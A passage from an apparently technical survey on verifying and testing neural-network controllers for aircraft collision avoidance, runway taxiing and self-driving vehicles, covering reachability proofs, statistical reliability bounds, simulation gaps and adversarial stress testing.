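The analysis starts from collisions and works backwards. Bak and Tran count two aircraft as colliding if they are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and at the same height. They divide these states into 1,267,200 groups by position, speed, heading, previous advice and whether the aircraft were changing height relative to each other. For each group, the algorithm calculates where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. It runs the networks on the grid cells there and keeps only the cells where the advice would have led to the collision. It then repeats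 the step from those cells. If the chain reaches a state in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range, the algorithm has found a complete path from a normal start to a collision. If every chain ends before reaching such a state, the rounded system is safe.

The algorithm usually found a collision in less than a minute, and Bak and Tran confirmed the collisions by replaying them on the original networks without rounding. In one case, a slow aircraft begins to turn as soon as a fast one comes within range, but it cannot get out of the way in time. In another, one aircraft is already leaving the other's path when the system turns it back. A third encounter lasts 159 seconds. A few seconds before the collision, the network's input for the direction to the other aircraft jumps from −180 to 180 degrees, although the physical situation has barely changed, and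 the advice switches from a weak left turn to a strong right one.

Random simulation would have made the system look much safer. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters with the aircraft at the same height and found an average of 17 collisions per batch, or about one in 88,000 encounters. When the aircraft were also changing height relative to each other, the average was 0.07 per batch, or one in about 21 million. In this second set of simulations, no collision involved an avoiding aircraft flying faster than 343 feet per second, whereas the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second.

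Bak and Tran did prove that the rounded system has no collisions under a narrower range of conditions, with the avoiding aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. Airliners cruise more slowly than this, so the result would help few unmanned aircraft. The proof also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 1,200 feet per second each close by 2,400 feet in that time, so the proof does not strictly rule out an aircraft passing through the 500-foot zone between checks. Bak and Tran note that known methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

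The collisions are consistent with the 2017 proofs. None of the properties that the developers wrote down ruled out collisions, so a network could satisfy all of them and still steer one aircraft into another.

### Reachability and why bounds widen

Unlike Bak and Tran's analysis, which worked backwards, most reachability analysis works forwards from a set of possible states. It calculates every command the controller might give in those states, then a set containing every state the vehicle could reach by the next step. The analysis repeats this for each later step. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for the period the analysis covers.

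The exact set of reachable states quickly becomes complicated, so the analysis encloses it in a simpler shape that also contains states the vehicle cannot reach. The next step has to follow those states too, and its own enclosing shape adds more. The computed sets can therefore grow even when the real vehicle settles down.

The taxiing steering law gives a simple example. Suppose that the estimates are exact and that the aircraft starts within 1 metre of the centreline and 1 degree of its direction. For small angles, with p in metres and θ in degrees, one second of motion is approximately

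p ← p + 0.087θ

θ ← 0.56θ − 0.74p

Both right-hand sides use the old values. If the analysis keeps separate ranges for p and θ, the ranges after one step are ±1.09 metres and ±1.3 degrees. The offset range grows to ±1.66 metres after five steps, which is outside Boeing's limit of 1.5, and to ±2.9 metres after ten. But no aircraft that starts in this set gets more than 1.09 metres from the line, and after ten seconds every one is within 0.23 metres of it.

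This is the same error as in the two-unit network, where separate ranges hid a connection. The aircraft that reaches 1.09 metres started at 1 metre, pointing 1 degree outward, and after one second it has begun to turn back. But the separate ranges for position and heading also allow an aircraft at 1.09 metres that points 1.3 degrees outward. No starting state leads to that combination, yet the analysis has to include it in every later step.

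One remedy is to use tilted shapes that preserve the connection between offset and heading. These shapes can represent the reachable set exactly for linear motion such as this, but a network in the loop adds its own enclosure errors. Another remedy is to divide the states into small cells and follow each one, which takes more computation. Researchers used cells to verify a simplified relative of ACAS Xu at one fixed speed for each aircraft, which took 227 hours of processor time. Bak and Tran's backward method analyzed the larger networks at the same speeds in about a minute, though only for the rounded system.

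### The missing specification for camera images

ACAS Xu has five numerical inputs, and an engineer can write down the range of each. The taxiing camera's 8-by-16 image supplies 128, and no formula defines which combinations of pixel values a runway can produce. Allowing all of them would include random noise and pictures of other things, for which no network could give a correct offset. The usual alternative is to take a recorded image and allow a small change to every pixel. This covers sensor noise, but Katz and colleagues point out that it leaves out skid marks on the runway and changes in lighting.

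Katz and colleagues replaced the missing formula with a second neural network that generates runway images. They first trained it as a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to produce images that another network cannot distinguish from the training images, here taken from a flight simulator. The generator's inputs are the offset, the heading error and two extra numbers that represent other variation, such as whether a dash of the centreline is visible. They then trained a smaller network to imitate the generator, because the verifier could not handle the original design.

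When the generator's output feeds into the taxiing network, the two form a single network with four inputs instead of 128. Katz and colleagues divided the offsets and headings into 16,384 cells and used a verifier to find the smallest and largest possible steering angles in each. They then calculated which cells the aircraft could reach next.

They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting offset if its heading error is reasonably small. The runway extends 10 metres to either side of the centreline, so this property is much looser than Boeing's 1.5-metre requirement. They also proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway with a heading error of up to 10 degrees reaches a region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there. Here the calculated sets shrink instead of growing, because the controller steers towards the centreline and the cells are small enough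 to preserve much of the connection between offset and heading. The analysis was inconclusive for some states near the edge with the aircraft pointing outward.

The guarantee covers only images that the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues measured the distance from each training image to the nearest generated one and found that most were close, but they did not expect the generator to reproduce any training image exactly. So the proof may not strictly cover even the training images, let alone images of another runway. The team also narrowed the range of the two extra inputs from ±1 to ±0.8 after finding early on that the generator often produced flawed images near the extremes. This correction was sensible, but it made the set of images covered by the proof depend partly on the team's judgement of what looked right.

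Verifying the combined network is now routine. For the taxiing problems in the 2026 competition, tools had to check whether the network's steering output stays within a margin of a simpler linear formula, and nine tools settled all 60. However, faster verifiers do not make the generator more faithful to a real runway.

### Replacing the camera with a table of errors

In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) replaced the camera and the network with a table of how often the network makes each mistake, which avoided the need to describe images. They sorted the offset and heading into a few classes and ran Boeing's network on 11,108 labelled images. For one heading class, the network was correct 51.6% of the time and confused it with the straight-ahead class 37.7% of the time.

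These frequencies, together with a simple model of the aircraft and its controller, form a Markov chain, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. A program called a probabilistic model checker can then calculate the chance that the aircraft ever goes more than 8 metres from the centreline or turns more than 35 degrees away from it. The size of the table depends on the number of classes, not the size of the network, so the method works for networks too large for any verifier. Because the frequencies are estimated from a sample, the team also calculated confidence intervals for the final probabilities.

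The result is a failure probability, not a proof that failure is impossible, and it depends on the images used to build the table. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the distribution of images is fixed, with no environment shift, and that the test set is drawn independently from it. The table would therefore be out of date if low sun became more common.

The chain also treats each reading as an independent draw from the table. At 5 metres per second, a fifty-metre tyre mark beside the centreline appears in about ten successive images. If each image independently had a 37.7% chance of the same mistake, ten in a row would occur about once in 17,000 passes. But if the tyre mark causes the mistake, all ten readings may be wrong every time the aircraft passes it. The calculation could then greatly underestimate the risk of leaving the taxiway.

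### Contracts between components

An engineer can also leave the network out of the proof and work out how accurate its estimates must be. In the taxiing example, let e be the largest error in the estimated offset, in metres, and h the largest error in the estimated heading, in degrees. Together, these errors can make the steering command wrong by up to 0.74e + 0.44h degrees. In the small-angle model above, an aircraft that starts on the centreline, pointing along it, stays within 1.5 metres of it if this sum is at most 1.08 degrees, however the errors vary from one image to the next. For example, errors of up to 0.5 metres and 1.6 degrees would be acceptable.

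This derived assumption can serve as a contract. The network's developer has to show that the errors stay within the two limits, and the controller's developer proves that the aircraft is then safe. The second proof makes no assumption about what the images look like. The limits also give the network's developer a specific target. Boeing's network would miss it by a wide margin, because its errors averaged 1.185 metres and 7.86 degrees when Păsăreanu and colleagues tested it.

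In October 2026, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues proposed in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* to base the assurance of much larger systems on such contracts. They consider vehicles and robots that use foundation models, which are large general-purpose networks such as those that interpret both images and language. They think a complete proof about such a model is far from technically feasible, and for many open-ended tasks nobody can state what it should prove. They would instead divide the system into components, state what each one assumes and guarantees, and prove that the guarantees of one component satisfy the assumptions of the next.

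Zheng and colleagues would also verify the meaning of the information that passes between components. A perception system may send a heading in degrees to a controller that expects radians, and checking only that the message contains a number would not detect the error. The jump from −180 to 180 degrees in ACAS Xu is a similar interface problem. They want interfaces to specify units, coordinate systems, time stamps and uncertainty, and to allow "unknown" as an answer. If a developer later replaces the network, the proof about the controller remains valid as long as the new network satisfies the same contract.

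The proposal is a research agenda and has not yet been demonstrated on such systems. Its most important limitation, which Zheng and colleagues recognise, is that the assumptions in a contract must also hold in operation. If a perception component leaves a pedestrian out of its description of a scene, the planner may plan correctly for a street with no pedestrian in it. They accept that developers will need to test the link between the description and the physical world where they cannot prove it, and to monitor the assumptions during operation.

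The taxiing proof makes assumptions about the aircraft's speed and the time between images, both of which are easy to measure and check on board. It also assumes limits on the estimation errors. These are much harder to check, because measuring an error requires the true offset. If satellite positioning were reliable and accurate enough to supply the true offset at every step, there would be little reason to use the camera.

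Statistical evidence about the network does not easily fill this gap. In a ten-minute taxi with one image per second, the network makes 600 estimates. If a conformal guarantee puts 95% of them within the limits, about 30 may fall outside, but the proof about the controller requires all 600 to be inside. Adding up the individual risks shows that a 99% chance of this allows each estimate a failure probability of about one in 60,000. To support that figure, the developer would need at least tens of thousands of independent labelled images from the conditions in which the aircraft will operate.

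## Counting failure-free hours and miles

A developer who has to show that a network's estimates fail less than once in 60,000 images can test the network and count the failures. The same method works for a whole aircraft or car, with flight hours or miles in place of images. It requires no access to the network's parameters and no model of what the camera sees, so it suits learned controllers. But it takes a very large number of trials, and the result applies only to the conditions tested.

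### The 3/n bound

Suppose each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n trials all succeed is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

This falls to 5% when np equals ln 20, or about 3. After n trials without a failure, the tester can therefore state with 95% confidence that

p < 3/n

95% confidence means that a system with a failure rate above the limit would have had less than a 5% chance of passing the test. Demonstrating a limit of one error in 60,000 images requires 180,000 independent images without an error. If one error occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/n and the test needs about 285,000 images.

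The test takes 3 billion failure-free hours for aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need 342 years to complete it.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) did this calculation for cars in *Driving to Safety*. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on US roads. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. Cars exactly as safe as human drivers would pass this test only one time in twenty. Measuring their death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

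Less severe events need fewer test miles because they happen more often. US police reports record 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough evidence of a rate no higher than that. Real cars will have some failures, so Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries. The crash records of driverless fleets, discussed later, add evidence that Kalra and Paddock did not have.

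### Attempts to avoid the long test

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993) examined several ways to shorten such tests. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testing one copy would take 1.14 million years on average to produce the first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at the same time would take 114 years.

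Testers could instead fix each fault they find and extrapolate the falling failure rate. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input was 0.98 after the first fix and 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes. But at ten inputs per second, finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority answer. If each version gives a wrong answer once in a million executions, and their errors are independent, two or more will be wrong together about three times in a trillion executions. At one execution per second, that is one failure in about 93 million hours.

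Independence is hard to establish. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and shared errors far more often than independence would predict. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the versions fail together once in 10 million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably show no joint failure, yet the system would fail over 300 times as often as it would if the versions failed independently. Similarly, two neural networks trained on the same summer images may both fail in snow.

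Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian reasoning. They consider an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees t₀ hours without a failure. The chance of a further t hours without one is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another million is about 0.1%. An observer who wants to conclude from only 1,000 hours of testing that the controller has an even chance of running for a million more without failure must already believe, before the test begins, that it can run for roughly that long.

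Littlewood and Strigini consider the one-in-a-billion requirement meaningful. It corresponds to about a 10% chance that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has even one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they report that some people had used their earlier argument to defend certification without any demonstration of the required rate. They disagree. If nobody can demonstrate the rate, they think the authority should acknowledge its limited confidence, openly accept a less strict requirement or keep the system out of service. They also deny having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and on what other evidence exists.

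### Combining prior evidence with miles driven

Developers have other evidence before a road test, such as proofs about a backup system. A Bayesian analysis can include this evidence, but it normally needs a complete prior distribution, which few assessors could justify because it specifies how probable every possible failure rate is. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial description of the prior, and uses the distribution matching that description that gives the least favourable result.

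Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to Kalra and Paddock's problem. Their assessor has confidence θ that the car meets a design goal ε of one death per 9.2 billion miles, 100 times better than human drivers. The claim to be shown is only that the death rate is below the human rate p. In the worst case, the car either just meets its design goal or is just worse than p, where it has the best chance of passing the test undetected. After n miles without a death, confidence in the claim is

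C = θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)]

When θ is 90%, C reaches 95% after 69 million miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's distance, but it takes 476 million miles when θ is 10%.

The saving therefore depends on whether the assessor can justify the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a simple safety subsystem, such as one that brings the car to a stop, could provide much of this confidence because engineers can verify it by conventional means. Optimism about the neural network alone does not justify the shorter test. The method also cannot support a claim stricter than the design goal, however many miles the car drives. Once people have died, it requires far more driving than the classical analysis. After 43 deaths, showing a death rate 20% below that of human drivers takes about 79 billion miles even with θ at 90%, compared with 5 billion in the classical analysis.

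Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, extend the method to the probability that software will handle a given number of future demands without failure. They stress that a prior distribution that is cautious for one claim may be optimistic for another. They also cite earlier work in which small departures from independence between trials changed the results considerably. For a car, a week of glare could break independence by causing several failures close together. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, one of Zhao's co-authors writes that strong claims remain hard to prove and depend heavily on prior confidence.

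### When glare becomes more common

The 3/n bound applies to the mix of conditions in the test. A change in that mix can raise the failure rate of unchanged software, as with low sun in the earlier taxiing example. Suppose a driving system fails once in 10 million miles in clear conditions and once in 100,000 miles in glare. With glare on 1% of the miles, it fails once in about 5 million miles overall. If the operator shifts its service towards dawn and dusk, so that glare affects 20% of the miles, the system fails once in about 480,000 miles, roughly ten times as often.

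Suppose the developer had driven 3 million miles under the old schedule without a failure, which had a 55% chance. The 3/n bound would have correctly put the failure rate below one per million miles, but under the new schedule the actual rate is twice that limit.

The old test still supports a weaker limit. Only 30,000 of its miles were in glare, so a system that fails once in 10,000 miles of glare, and never in clear conditions, would have had a 5% chance of passing. With glare now on 20% of the miles, that system fails once in 50,000 miles, which is the best limit the developer can now claim. This limit is 20 times weaker than the original because glare has become 20 times as common. In general, the developer must multiply 3/n by the largest factor by which any condition's share of the miles has grown. If a condition such as snow never occurred in the test, that factor is infinite and the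 test gives no useful limit.

This calculation requires a list of conditions and their shares. Zhao and colleagues avoid the list by asking how confident the assessor is that a new city is no more dangerous than the old one. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles in the old city without a death, enough for 95% confidence there. The further miles it needs in the new city are then:

| Confidence that the new city is no more dangerous | Further miles without a death |
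|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

The last figure is higher than the old city's requirement because the assessor had 90% confidence that the car met its design goal in the old city, but has only the weaker belief that it is probably no worse in the new one. Driving more miles in the old city can even increase the number required in the new one. A very long perfect record in the old city is consistent with a car that is safe everywhere, but also with one that is nearly perfect there and unsafe in the new city, and miles in the old city cannot rule out the second possibility.

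### After a software update

Zhao and colleagues use the same calculation for a new version of the software. If the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is no worse than the old one, it needs about 19 million more miles.

Miles driven before an update don't automatically count afterward, because the update can affect situations it was not meant to change. Retraining a network on images with glare changes parameters that the network also uses for images of rain and clear roads. Littlewood and Strigini note that a bad fix to ordinary software can increase the failure rate by any amount, and that long operation seems to be the only way to gain confidence that it has not. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts testing as support for a reliability claim only if the software version is the same, and calls for some road testing of every version.

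Frequent updates make this a serious limitation. Kalra and Paddock's fleet of 100 cars covers about 22 million miles a year. With monthly updates, each version drives about 1.8 million miles, so even a record with no failures supports an upper limit on the failure rate of only one per 610,000 miles. Human drivers average one death per 92 million miles.

The developer can recover some of the old evidence by running the new version on recorded sensor data. If the new version gives the same commands as the old one throughout, the car would have taken the same path. Once a command differs, the car would have moved somewhere else, so the recording no longer shows what its camera would have seen.

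### Importance sampling

Simulation makes it easier to repeat tests after each update. According to Zhao and colleagues, Waymo had driven over 20 million miles on roads and over 10 billion in simulation by 2020. But most runs in plain random simulation are uneventful. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) gives the example of a four-legged robot that fails in 3.6 of every 10,000 runs, so observing 100 failures takes about 280,000 runs.

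Importance sampling reduces this number by simulating dangerous conditions more often than they occur, then correcting for the excess. If P(s) is the frequency of scenario s in operation and Q(s) its frequency in the simulation, the estimated failure rate from N runs is

(1/N) Σ w(sᵢ) f(sᵢ), with w(s) = P(s)/Q(s)

where f(sᵢ) is 1 if run i fails and 0 otherwise.

For example, suppose the taxiing system fails only when low sun, standing water and worn paint occur together. This happens on one run in 10,000, and the system then fails one time in ten, so the overall failure rate is one in 100,000. Ordinary simulation would need 10 million runs to produce 100 failures. If the engineer instead includes the combination in half of the runs, 2,000 runs will produce about 100 failures. Each has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, and the estimate is

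100 × 0.0002 / 2,000 = 0.00001

This is the correct rate, from one five-thousandth as many runs.

The estimate is proportional to the assumed frequency of the dangerous combination. If the combination occurs on one run in 1,000 rather than the assumed one in 10,000, the true failure rate is ten times the estimate. An engineer who later learns the right frequency can change the weights without repeating the simulation, which is useful when only the mix of conditions has shifted.

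The engineer also has to know where the failures are. Suppose the system has another failure that occurs once in 50,000 runs in ordinary conditions. The 1,000 ordinary runs in the simulation have a 98% chance of missing it. If they do, the estimate stays at one in 100,000, while the true rate is three times as high. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) describes this problem in a mathematical test case with three separate failure regions, where methods that adjust Q as they learn can easily overlook the third and give a biased result.

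Importance sampling has found failures in realistic systems. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applied two methods to a commercial self-driving truck system, in a scenario where another vehicle merges into the truck's lane and noise distorts that vehicle's perceived position. Both methods found failures where ordinary random testing found none. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) adds a margin of error that is valid for a finite number of runs. This margin accounts for sampling error but not for errors in the simulator.

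### Simulated and real failure rates

Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, and that the main doubts were now about the test equipment and the program that judges whether each test succeeded. For learned controllers, it is also uncertain whether simulated images affect the network as real ones would.

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the differences between simulated and real driving. A simulator that is too easy gives false confidence, and one with unrealistic faults raises false alarms. Only 61 of the studies reported more than one kind of measurement, such as both image quality and driving behaviour. Even those measurements do not establish which differences change a test's result.

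An experiment with a small model car shows both kinds of error. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested two driving systems on indoor tracks with obstacles. One was a network trained by imitation to steer from camera images. The other used a laser-type depth sensor and separate programs for detecting obstacles, planning and control. The team ran matching tests in reality, in full simulation, with the real car receiving simulated sensor data, and in mixed reality, where the real car received real sensor data with simulated objects added. Neither system failed on an easy course. The other results, as failures out of the number of runs, were:

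| System and course | Real | Simulated | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, harder course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Depth-sensor system, harder course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Depth-sensor system, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 |

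The unfamiliar room is an environment shift, and the simulator reproduced none of its effect on the camera network. The team thinks this is because the simulated scenery did not include the visual change. On the harder course, they gave the depth-sensor system's planner the true obstacle positions, and the real-world failures disappeared, which identified perception as the cause.

With so few runs, a difference such as 4 of 8 against 0 of 8 could be partly chance, though 0 of 5 against 5 of 5 is much harder to explain by chance. Mixed reality matched the real failure counts in every row, but it still requires a real car in a real place, so it cannot supply millions of runs.

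Studies of robot arms also find large simulation errors in both directions. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), every learned policy's success rate was higher in simulation than in reality, by 9 to 31 percentage points. Among paired runs with different outcomes, 57 succeeded only in simulation and 10 only in reality. One reason was that the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one and easier to knock out of place. In *DREAM* (2026), simulated success rates were mostly 7 to 14 points too low. In *SimFoundry* (2026), one policy succeeded at stacking dishes in every real run but in only 34% of simulated ones.

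The simulators in *DREAM* and *SimFoundry* nevertheless ranked the policies correctly on the tasks described. A correct ranking helps a developer choose between policies, but an authority needs to know the actual failure rate to apply a limit on it.

Pairing real runs with simulations of the same situations can correct some of the error. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang et al., 2025) adjusts the average result of the real runs for how typical those runs were. Suppose the success rate is 80% in 100 real runs and 90% in simulations of the same 100 situations. In simulations of another 10,000 situations from the same mix, it is 85%, which suggests that the original 100 were easier than average. If the adjustment is applied in full, the estimated real success rate is 80 + (85 − 90), or 75%.

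How much simulation helps depends on the correlation ρ between real and simulated results. With plentiful simulation and the best weighting, the variance of the estimate falls to 1 − ρ² times its original value. A correlation of 0.9 reduces the number of real runs needed by about 80%, while a correlation of 0.3 reduces it by only 9%. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a similar method, SureSim, in which extra simulation did not improve precision when the correlation was low.

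These methods work best for common outcomes. If a system fails once in a million miles, a few hundred matched runs will almost certainly contain no real failure, so the developer has no data on whether the simulator's failures correspond to real ones. For this reason, Luo and colleagues treat rare events and known types of failure as a separate part of validation.

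## Searching for failures: stress tests and adversarial tests

Random testing samples conditions about as often as the developer expects them to occur, so a reliable system produces almost no failures. A developer who needs examples of rare failures can search for them instead, using the result of each run to choose the conditions for the next and moving towards those in which the system does worst.

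Random testing and adversarial search can give very different failure rates for the same system. In the merging scenario of *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, the truck never collided in 2,000 random runs with noise in the other vehicle's perceived position. By the 3/n bound, its collision rate under these conditions was below 0.15%. A search method then made it collide in 94.6% of 300 runs. The two results are consistent because the 94.6% measures how well the search had learned to produce harmful errors, not how often such errors occur. *VLAMotor* (2026), which tests robot policies, likewise treats a higher failure rate as a sign of a more effective test rather than a worse policy.

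### Scoring how close a run came to failing

Falsification starts from a written requirement and looks for a simulated run that violates it. A plain pass or fail gives the search little guidance when nearly every run passes, so the developer uses a robustness score, which measures by how much a run met or missed the requirement. For Boeing's 1.5-metre limit, a suitable score is

ρ = min over t of (1.5 − |p(t)|)

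where p(t) is the offset at time t. A run that strays at most 0.4 metres from the line scores 1.1, and one that strays 1.3 metres scores 0.2. Both pass, but the second came much closer to failing, so an optimiser tries similar conditions next. A run that strays 4 metres scores −2.5 and is a counterexample. One common optimiser, the cross-entropy method, draws conditions from a distribution, keeps the runs with the lowest scores, shifts the distribution towards them and repeats.

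In 2020 Fremont and colleagues tested TaxiNet with VerifAI, a toolkit that supports this kind of search. The Boeing researchers gave their partners in Berkeley the network without describing its training images, so the testers did not know what gaps the images had. For each test, the team set six parameters: sideways position, distance along the runway, heading, cloud type, rain and time of day. A flight simulator then generated the camera images and simulated the aircraft's motion for 30 seconds. Because the aircraft could start up to 8 metres from the centreline, the team relaxed the requirement. The aircraft had to come within 1.5 metres of the line in the first 10 seconds and stay there.

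TaxiNet met this requirement in only 55.2% of more than 4,000 runs, and in 9.1% the aircraft left the runway. Failures were common enough to find by random sampling, so these figures are true frequencies. But they apply to the mix of conditions the team specified, with every daylight hour equally likely and headings up to 30 degrees off, which is harsher than ordinary taxiing.

Plotting the scores against each parameter revealed three causes. The network did badly in the dim light of early morning. The aircraft also veered off completely about 1,450 metres along the runway, where another runway crosses it and hides the markings. The third cause was the aircraft's own shadow, which entered the picture shortly after noon. On clear afternoons performance rose and fell irregularly, although the images were bright, and the irregularity disappeared when the testers repeated the runs with shadows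 switched off in the simulator. A tyre mark had so little effect that they dropped it from the tests. They also reran the counterexamples with the true offset and heading in place of the network's estimates. The aircraft then met the requirement every time, so the network's estimates caused the failures, not the steering law.

The team retrained the network on the same number of images, drawn from the full range of test conditions:

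| Version of TaxiNet | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on randomly drawn conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with extra weight on the crossing and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

Retraining removed the dependence on time of day and cloud, but even the last version usually strayed several metres from the line at the crossing, and it did worse than the other retrained versions on the rest of the runway. In another experiment, the team further trained the network that had scored 82%. Adding general images raised its score to 85%, while adding images of the crossing lowered it to 73%. Even the best version failed on 14% of runs, which Fremont and colleagues called clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, though they noted that nobody meant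 to deploy this prototype.

### Looking for the most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure, whereas falsification accepts any violation, however far-fetched. It uses reinforcement learning to train a second learner, which controls disturbances in the simulator, such as sensor noise, to make the tested system fail. At each step, the learner's reward is the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose. If the run ends without a failure, the learner receives a large penalty, which grows with the distance from failure. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the highest total reward corresponds to the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in failure.

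Julian and colleagues applied this method to their small taxiing network, also in 2020. In 400 ordinary simulations, the aircraft was never more than about a metre from the centreline after 20 seconds. For the stress test, they allowed each pixel in the 8-by-16 image to change by up to δ, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Searching over 128 pixels at each step would have been infeasible, so they used a network verifier to find the pattern of a given size that moved the steering command furthest. The search then only had to choose the size and direction of the change for each image.

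With δ at 0.027, about seven grey levels out of 255, the search found no way to push the aircraft 10 metres off the line. With δ at 0.028, it succeeded after 26 images. At 0.035, pushing steadily to the left was not enough, but the search found a sequence that turned the aircraft right and then sharply left, off the taxiway. Random patterns of the same strength never moved the aircraft more than 5 metres from the line, even when the team picked the most harmful of 5,000 for each image.

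The failures also had a cause an engineer could understand. The network was easiest to mislead when the aircraft crossed the centreline in a gap between two painted dashes. When the team replayed the same disturbances from other starting points, the aircraft reached the edge only if it crossed in a gap.

### Newer driving policies

Researchers have since applied most of these methods to larger systems. The 2026 truck study was the first to apply adaptive stress testing to a commercial driving system, although the truck's planner is based on rules and optimisation, not a learned policy. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) reports that UniAD and VAD, two learned policies that drive directly from camera images, perform notably worse when the surrounding traffic behaves adversarially. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (2025), all four autopilots, including LMDrive,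 which uses a language model, had problems mostly near the point where the right choice changes from waiting to going. Repeats of the same test there often gave different verdicts, so a single pass is weak evidence that the autopilot would pass again.

The shadow experiment changed one feature of the scene and kept the rest. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) did the same with pedestrians. They erased the pedestrian from the camera image in 246 real street scenes and compared the plans that six driving policies made with and without that person. Three of the policies were vision-language-action models, large networks that take in images and text and produce a planned path. They counted a response as avoidance if the plan shifted by at least half a metre and its distance from the pedestrian increased by at least half a metre.

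In 787 cases, the plan made with the pedestrian removed from the image would have passed within a metre of where that person went. When the pedestrian was in view, only 15 of the 787 plans (1.9%) avoided them. For every policy, making the image look like night shifted the average plan further than removing the pedestrian did. The policies' ranks on two standard benchmarks also did not match their ranks in these scenes. A policy can score well just because its plans are too short to reach anyone.

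These figures probably overstate the danger. The recorded car was standing still in most scenes, so the team gave the policies an input speed of 4 or 8 metres per second, which may have contradicted the images. The plans also covered only 2.5 seconds, and the policies could not correct them using the next image. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that these policies avoid pedestrians because they detect them.

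Developers also retrain these models on the failures they find. In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), one model's braking response on recorded real-world scenes rose from zero to 64% with one training method and to 44% with another, but its rate of unnecessary braking stayed at 100%.

### Whether the failures could really happen

A search that can change anything will usually find a failure, but a developer can fairly object that the failure would never occur. For example, no real camera produces the exact pixel patterns that a verifier computes. Fremont and colleagues avoided this problem by varying only the weather, the time of day and the aircraft's position, so each counterexample was a scene that could arise at an airport.

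Adaptive stress testing addresses the objection with its likelihood score, but the score is only as accurate as the noise model behind it. Julian and colleagues made the probability of a disturbance depend only on its size. Their model therefore rated a pattern computed to cause errors in the network as likely as random noise of the same size, even though the random noise never caused a failure. Their result shows a weakness in the gaps between dashes, but not how often it would cause an aircraft to leave the taxiway.

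The truck researchers used noise that represents the largest error the perception system's specification allows, so a sensor that meets the specification should do no worse. They also compared two search methods. The first, adaptive stress testing, kept finding variants of one unlikely pattern. The second repeatedly retrains a noise generator on the most dangerous runs so far. It caused only nine collisions in 300 runs, but the noise behind them was about as likely as the noise in ordinary random runs. To avoid four of the nine, the truck would have had to brake harder than it physically can. The other five were avoidable, so the planner's developers can fix them.

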